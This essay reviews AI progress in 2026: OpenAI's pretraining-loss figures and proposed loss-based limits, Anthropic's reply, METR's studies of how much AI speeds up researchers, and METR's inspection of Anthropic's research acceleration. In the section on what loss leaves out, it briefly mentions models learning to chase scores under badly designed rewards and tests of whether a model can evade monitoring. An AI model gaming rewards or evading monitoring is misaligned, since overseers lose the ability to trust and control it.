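In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wrote it to propose a safety measure in which AI companies would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

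The next month, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. He supported this partly by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers from this comparison, and the table combines them with those in Pachocki's essay.

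| Model | Released | Log-perplexity of base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 2026 | 0.76 | – |

For most of three years, the base models underneath OpenAI's main products barely improved at predicting the company's code. The loss fell by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which were two years apart, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had about the same loss as GPT-4.

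The products improved greatly over the same period. GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI, are 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's public index also shows improvement, with o1 at about 143 and o3 at about 147. According to IT之家, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

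The sceptics of 2024 were therefore partly right about pretraining but wrong about what would follow. A forecast that OpenAI's base models would hardly improve over the next year would have been fairly accurate, but the company's products still improved with the arrival of reasoning models, which steepened the trend on most of the measures that Epoch AI tested.

The leak about Orion also looks accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and its loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than half the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The Information had compared Orion's improvement with the step from GPT-3, an older and weaker model, to GPT-4, which would have been larger still. The anonymous employees described OpenAI's pretraining better than Altman, its chief executive, did, though his four words were vague enough to be true of AI as a whole.

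GPT-4.5 is also the best evidence against the idea that the scaling laws had failed, because its loss fell. Two months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released o3, which had a worse base model but a much higher AECI score. OpenAI seems to have put its money where returns were higher, rather than run into a limit. Raschka goes further, taking OpenAI's record as support for his view that pretraining never plateaued and had only become boring. He is probably right about what pretraining could still do, but customers were using models whose base loss had hardly changed since 2023.

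Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as its computing budget should have allowed. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. That chart would come much closer to settling the 2024 dispute, because scaling laws relate loss to computation, not to dates.

### Seven times faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model.

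This is acceleration as measured by loss, and it is all the more impressive because, under a scaling law, steady growth in computing produces smaller and smaller drops in loss. A larger drop therefore means that OpenAI increased its computing unusually fast, found better methods or data, or did some of each. The share of avoidable loss that has gone depends on the minimum that a perfect predictor would score, which Pachocki acknowledges OpenAI doesn't know. If the minimum on OpenAI's code is 0.6, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and the 2026 model is 0.16 above it, so about half of the avoidable loss has gone. If the minimum is 0.3, only a quarter has.

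The factor of seven is in large part due to slow progress in the earlier years. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 in 15 months at most. That is at least 0.064 a year, about three times the average that Cotra and colleagues found for the whole period before 2026. Their earlier line combines this quick drop with a long flat stretch. The pace of 2026 is at most about two and a half times that of the quick drop, and the later line covers less than a year of releases.

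In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. There is reason to believe him, because he could easily have credited the company's own AI with most of the gain in an essay that goes on to predict great things from AI research on pretraining.

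In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks that public information already explains most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud. In gw's view, OpenAI could then use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for a major training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months. gw calls this explanation the hypothesis to beat rather than a certainty, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

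The numbers fit this account reasonably well. A straight line from GPT-3.5's 0.99 in 2022 to the 0.76 of late 2026 falls by roughly 0.06 a year. Progress was behind that line for most of 2024 and 2025, and much of the steep fall in 2026 may have been catching up to it. OpenAI's pretraining would then have slowed and recovered, with no rise in its long-run pace.

The next few models should help to distinguish a recovery from a lasting acceleration. Pachocki expects new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the 2026 rate, or about fourteen months at 0.06 a year. The unreleased model that METR left out of its fit already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so loss had not stopped falling by November, but one more model can't establish how long the fall will continue.

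Other evidence on the causes is indirect. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Anthropic's recent gains therefore can't have come only from very large training runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the sources of efficiency by training small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's figure, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less in large models.

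### Whether the fall is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on the limits of scaling, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. That could happen in several ways, and the published figures make some of them much less plausible than others.

One possibility is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that barely shows on the chart.

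If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, the flat stretch after GPT-4 was less flat than it looks. An extra fall of 0.05 over about three years would reduce METR's factor from seven to roughly four and weaken the case that pretraining had stalled. The change would not explain the drop in 2026, which came long afterwards. Another change of tokenizer in 2026 could explain some of that drop, but only if OpenAI had moved to shorter tokens.

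Luck is a poor explanation for the fall in loss from about 0.9 to 0.76 across several models in succession, even though the test set is small, as OpenAI admits. Suppose the set had only 10,000 tokens, and that the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of a model's score would be 2 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.02. The real error would be larger, because neighbouring tokens in a program are related. But OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample shifts all the scores together and mostly cancels out in comparisons. Luck could still easily account for the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3.

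The choice of text is a more serious problem. Adding more code to the training data can lower a model's loss on code without improving its predictions of other text. Newer models may also have trained on more material that resembles OpenAI's code, including programs that earlier OpenAI models wrote. Because their own models had trained on different data, Patel and Han refused to compare them by loss on a fixed dataset and used the results of ten simple benchmarks instead. Pachocki partly concedes the point. He says GPT-2 and GPT-3 are missing from the chart because their training data made their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability. He chose the company's code because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most.

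As a partial check, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is well below GPT-4's level, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's low scores come from something peculiar to its own training data. Both companies may still have trained on a growing share of code. The best check would be for OpenAI to publish the same models' losses on ordinary prose, or on several kinds of text, measured per byte instead of per token so that the choice of tokenizer didn't affect the comparison.

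Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units. Only the shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared, not their values.

### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan did not dispute that OpenAI's loss had fallen, but he objected to treating it as a measure of capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. For example, a limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on the AECI, but allowed o3, which scored 149.

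He also warned that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Lorica also reports from the same reply that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability indices, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the companies. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have its own reasons for disliking OpenAI's measure, but Kaplan's central argument relies on figures OpenAI published.

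Pachocki had already acknowledged most of these weaknesses in his essay, including that reasoning at length before answering greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity, and that companies' figures are hard to compare. The disagreement is about how much weight to give the loss despite them. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better base models, and that later training brings out what is already there. His main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the models began producing groundbreaking results once the company moved to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

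There is no reason to doubt the results or their timing, but they don't show that the lower loss caused the improvement. OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning over the same period, and mathematics is one of the subjects where reinforcement learning works best. The fair test would be to give an older base model the same further training and see how many of the problems it solved. Pachocki himself writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A loss of 0.69 therefore predicts how well a model will guess OpenAI's code, but gives a much vaguer idea of what else it will be able to do.

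The essay's boldest claim is that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as suddenly as the results in mathematics did, as soon as 2027. Pachocki argues by analogy that simple ideas have gone unnoticed for years in deep learning too, and that an AI might find many of them at once. He also notes the analogy's main weakness, that deep learning relies more on experiments. A computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas an idea for pretraining may work in a small model and fail in a large one, and testing it at scale is expensive. The published losses give the forecast little support, because OpenAI says automation played only a minor part in the acceleration of 2026. "Conceivably" also commits him to very little, so the published losses should change an outsider's view much more than the forecast should.

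## Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work

Pachocki gave automation only a small share of the credit for OpenAI's gains in pretraining, but many claims of acceleration start from what researchers and engineers report about their own work. They have the most direct experience of the tools, and if AI multiplies their output, the next models should arrive sooner. This multiple is usually called "uplift", but people use the word for three quantities that can differ a great deal: the time saved on a task, the value of what a person produces, and the speed of a laboratory's progress.

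### Time saved and value produced

METR (2026) illustrates the difference between time and value with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time a pull request takes and the engineer still divides the day equally, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests.

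The old workload took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 33%. The new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI and takes eight with it, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value is between these two figures, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the gain is 41%.

The range widens when AI makes one kind of work much faster. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 67% measured on the old workload, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on the new workload. METR's staff use "Cadillac tasks" to mean jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick. A researcher who gets an elaborate dashboard in an hour may truthfully report saving a week, even though nobody would have spent a week on it.

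This ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and plan their day accordingly, which they may not.

### The trial of 2025

METR tested this between February and June 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models of the time. They had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so access to AI couldn't improve the result by leading them to choose easier work.

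The programmers completed 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts.

| Source | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and weeks of using it in the trial hardly changed their minds. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found the work easier with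 AI, which may be why it felt faster.

The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew the code very well. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that AI slows most programmers down, and the models they tested are long out of date. The gap of 39 percentage points between the effect the programmers remembered and the measured effect is the more lasting finding.

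Self-reports can also be too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which freelance programmers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but estimated their gain at about 35%. Becker and colleagues suspect that the AI's training data contained many similar programs. Because the size and direction of the error depend on the work, an outsider can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

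Across many studies, though, overestimates seem more common. In the research that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews, the highest figures come from users and vendors and the lowest from independent measurements, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. Some of that difference comes from comparing different tasks and measures. Another review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), points to the wording of questionnaires. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI made them faster, someone it slowed down can only disagree, and the slowdown may be counted as no effect.

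### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR (2026) started a larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

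METR judged that both estimates were probably too low, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The time records were unreliable too, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited.

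In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's first trial recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The measured slowdown is still a fair result for the tasks developers submitted, but AI may have helped more with the ones they left out.

METR concluded in February 2026 that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a newsletter covering the same months, stated with less hedging that recent models cause "material acceleration". The February conclusion fits the intervals better. Developers' refusals to do paid work without AI do suggest that it had become more useful, though some may have refused only because they found working without it unpleasant.

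One cheaper method is to examine records of people using AI. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. Another AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff actually spent gave a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

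METR treats these figures as rough upper limits on productivity gains. When METR checked the AI judge's time estimates, they were mostly longer than people's, and the transcripts leave out work done without AI. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the old speed and four hours in meetings does in eight hours what used to take 20, an uplift of 2.5. That figure depends on the new mix of tasks. If the same person also spent half the day coding before AI, the old workload would now take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6.

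### What technical workers reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them separately about speed and value. One of the value questions was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. METR also asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

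The sample was not representative. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey. METR also examined the responses of the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

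METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favours the view that this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may be harder to hand over to AI. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure what any group produced.

The 1.3 figure for March 2025 is close to the speedup that participants in the trial believed they were getting while AI was in fact slowing them down. The trial doesn't refute the survey answers, which came from other people working on other projects, but it is a good reason not to take 1.3 literally. The trend is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it may seem, because the median rose by 54% from 2025 to 2026 but respondents expected it to rise by only 25% over the following year.

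### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Relying on researchers' estimates risks underestimating AI's abilities as well as overestimating speed-ups. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a survey of sixteen employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was that the chance was below 50%, so an employee who chose it could still have thought the chance was 40%.

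In May 2026 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised both the question and the way Anthropic had used the answers. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. The survey began by telling staff that it was a main input into deciding whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and the heading above the crucial question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do.

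Five of the sixteen initially gave an answer other than "below 50%", and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but warned that staff might find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey. Anthropic then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question again.

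METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons from outside the survey. Its own tests showed that the model had clear limits, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's right to veto publication also weakens the review.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's research on overestimation. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a more doubtful analysis from the safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a low-confidence guess that AI was worth about as much as having everyone at the company work 1.55 times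 as fast.

Staff also overestimated what AI had achieved in individual cases. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that employees credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks. When the company followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than employees had thought, or different in kind. In some cases that had looked like independent discovery, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

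### From eight times as much code to an uplift

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions of their own speed. According to Anthropic's essay, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher and lead author on its original time-horizon study, tried to estimate how large the gain could be.

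Kwa started from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

$$Y = q_n^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of everything else, such as planning and writing, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If code rises by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, dividing the new output by the old gives the uplift:

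$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The calculation also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI doesn't help with other work, and that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits their research.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of researchers' time coding is assumed to have taken, and Kwa acknowledged being very unsure of that assumption. The uplift would be exactly 2 if coding had taken a third of their time, and about 1.7 if it had taken a quarter.

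How easily code can replace other work matters much less. If it is a poor replacement, researchers should spend less time coding as coding gets faster, and use the time saved for other work. They would then have to code about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they should spend most of the day coding, and coding about five times faster would be enough. Kwa's more general formula gives an uplift of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. These results are close partly by luck, because the formula is least sensitive to this assumption when code output has risen about 7.4 times.

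If other work is instead a strict bottleneck, each piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and of everything else. Even instant coding would then free only half of the day, so it could at most double a researcher's output and the amount of code the research could use. Kwa therefore argued that an eightfold rise in code rules this case out. But a strict bottleneck is still possible if at least six of every eight lines add nothing to the research.

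Anthropic's essay gives some reason to take bottlenecks seriously. It reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff have many more ideas than they can pursue.

The table shows how the uplift changes with the assumptions. The estimates for the smaller coding share and for the combination of long and low-value code use the simple formula above.

| Assumption | Uplift |
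|---|---|
| Kwa's starting assumptions | 2.83 |
| AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.84–2.08 |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the remaining gain is nearly worthless | about 1.6 |
| Coding took a third of researchers' time before AI | 2.0 |
| Other work is a strict bottleneck | at most 2.0 |
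| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 |

The figure of 1.83 for longer code comes from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. The combination of longer and nearly worthless code comes from Nate Rush, who co-led that trial. He thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure.

Kwa's central estimate was a speedup of about 2.5 times. One argument for a high figure is that code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from concise human code to longer AI code can't explain most of the later rise. A growing share of low-value code could explain more of it. The evidence for a substantial speedup is fairly good, but the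 claim that it is above two times depends on assumptions that only Anthropic has the data to check.

### From one researcher to a whole laboratory

A laboratory whose researchers work 2.8 times as fast does not progress 2.8 times as fast, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood Research suggests the approximation

$$R = L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

where *R* is the speed of research, *L* is the speed of the researchers and *C* is the computing available for experiments, each relative to its level without AI. If computing stays the same, Kwa's 2.83 becomes 1.77. Redwood also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers would not speed up. Overall progress is then two-thirds of 1.77 plus one-third, or about 1.5 times its former speed. Eight times as much code has become a gain of about half.

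The same steps give about 1.2 if the starting figure is 1.6, which follows from Rush's objection. The exponents are also guesses. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent on researchers' speed. Across that range, an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast.

The system card applies a similar argument to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic concluded that AI had less than doubled the pace of its overall progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood thinks an uplift of about 5.3 would be enough. People who accepted the staff's figure could therefore still disagree about how close the company was to doubling its pace.

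Repeated self-reports are better evidence of how much a speedup has changed than of how large it is. If people overstate their speedup by the same factor every year, the ratio between two years' answers is still correct. METR's survey medians of 1.3 and 2 are consistent with a true rise from 0.84, the speed implied by the 2025 trial, to about 1.3, and equally consistent with a rise from 1.3 to 2. AI helps more than it did in both cases, but the current gain is 30% in the first and 100% in the second. The same uncertainty about size applies to the staff polls and interviews that METR used in its November 2026 report on Anthropic.

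The overstatement may also grow over time, especially if people answer by thinking about hours saved. In METR's example of the engineer, the uplift on the new workload exceeded the gain in value by 9 percentage points when AI made pull requests twice as fast, and by 76 points when it made them five times as fast. As AI speeds up more tasks, reported time savings could rise much faster than the value of the work. Asking the same people about value every year would reduce this problem, and METR plans to repeat its survey with the same participants. But its 2026 respondents answered for all three dates in one sitting, so the reported rise since 2025 depends on how well they remembered working with the older tools.

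## METR's inspection of Anthropic and how forecasters responded

METR had warned for more than a year that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In August 2026 Anthropic invited METR's staff to examine how fast the company was improving its models and why. The inspection lasted eleven weeks and let METR check such impressions against the company's own records. Soon after METR published its findings, some well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI years earlier.

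### What Anthropic had said about itself

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic described very large gains on particular kinds of work and a smaller gain overall. Its June essay gave the eightfold rise in merged code and several other figures. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Claude's success rate on the hardest and least specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. We can't infer the whole company's pace from either figure, because most of a laboratory's work did not get 52 times faster.

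In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI (Benzinga, 2026). The company was less confident of this than before, because its models now scored too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. The report also disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2*, 2026).

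METR also read a confidential version of the risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. The confidential version gave Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration as a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would take it to mean a noticeably lower figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

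KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This outside inspection therefore found the opposite of the exaggeration that people who distrust AI companies usually worry about.

Anthropic had a reason to be careful with this number, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards its models need, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who described the investigation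 as the work of colleagues, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Anthropic's published speed-up figures rose during the inspection. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

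### What METR could see

METR published its main findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck was likely to stop it.

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of its progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures for the computing power used for each. METR also saw figures for staff numbers, code volume and spending on AI agents, as well as forecasts of a future model's performance. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, whose scope was agreed in advance and excluded especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration,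 met its team often and collected much of the data.

This was far more than outsiders normally get, but METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. It worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic declined a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. This kind of inspection is more likely to catch a mistaken interpretation than a mistaken score. If Anthropic had tested its newest models more generously than its old ones, such as by letting them spend more on each task, METR would have had to notice this from the records, though it did receive sample tasks and figures for what the agents spent on them.

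METR's team did not initially expect a marked acceleration, arguing that each further improvement tends to be harder to find and that progress depends heavily on growth in computing. Some other input would probably have had to grow a great deal to make up for both. Most of the team nevertheless concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and some disagreement remained within the team.

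### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The most precise number in METR's assessment compares two slopes on Anthropic's index, the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before:

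$$\frac{\text{points a year since October 2025}}{\text{points a year before}} \approx \frac{29}{15} \approx 1.9$$

In twelve months Anthropic had therefore made the progress that would have taken it nearly two years at its old rate.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions used to put benchmark results on a single scale. The assumption about how the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks is spread matters a lot. The closer together the hardest tasks are in difficulty, the smaller the gain in ability a model needs to raise its score by a given amount. METR tried several assumptions about this spread, and Brinsa reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

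A factor of 1.1 would hardly count as acceleration. Lewis's complaint that capability indices lack equal intervals therefore matters here, because the data don't strongly support one set of intervals over another. The index alone makes it likely that Anthropic has sped up, but the figure of 1.9 is less certain. METR's broader judgement of "around twice" also rests on evidence about training and research that the public can't see.

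### What the unreleased models add

In the spring, Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index, while it stood out on Anthropic's own index. Even someone who trusted Anthropic's index could attribute the result to one unusually good model and expect progress to return to its old rate.

Anthropic's unreleased models help to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting rise in the rate of progress. The Indian Express lists three that METR knew by number. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR placed unreleased models on its timeline by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. The table shows why these later dates are useful. It assumes an old rate of 15 points a year and gives the number of points by which Anthropic's best model would exceed the old trend.

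| What happened | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview brought a jump of 7 points, then the old rate resumed | 7 | 7 |
| The rate rose to 29 points a year in October 2025 and stayed there | 7 | 14 |

A single jump in scores and a lasting rise in the rate of progress predict the same score in April, so no analysis of Mythos Preview could have distinguished between them. Six months later their predictions differ by 7 points, or nearly half a year of progress at the old rate. The newer internal models' scores fitted a lasting rise better, and including them raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9.

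A mixture of the two explanations is still possible. When dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, this version predicts a gain of about 24 points over the next year, compared with 29 on METR's trend. Progress would therefore still be well above the earlier rate, though the acceleration would be smaller than METR's trend implies.

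Two of the unreleased models may also add little independent information. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as models that Anthropic released, and dprkay infers that each pair comes from a single pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If the inference is right, each pair should count as little more than one observation, and the case against a single jump depends mainly on the last few models.

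### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

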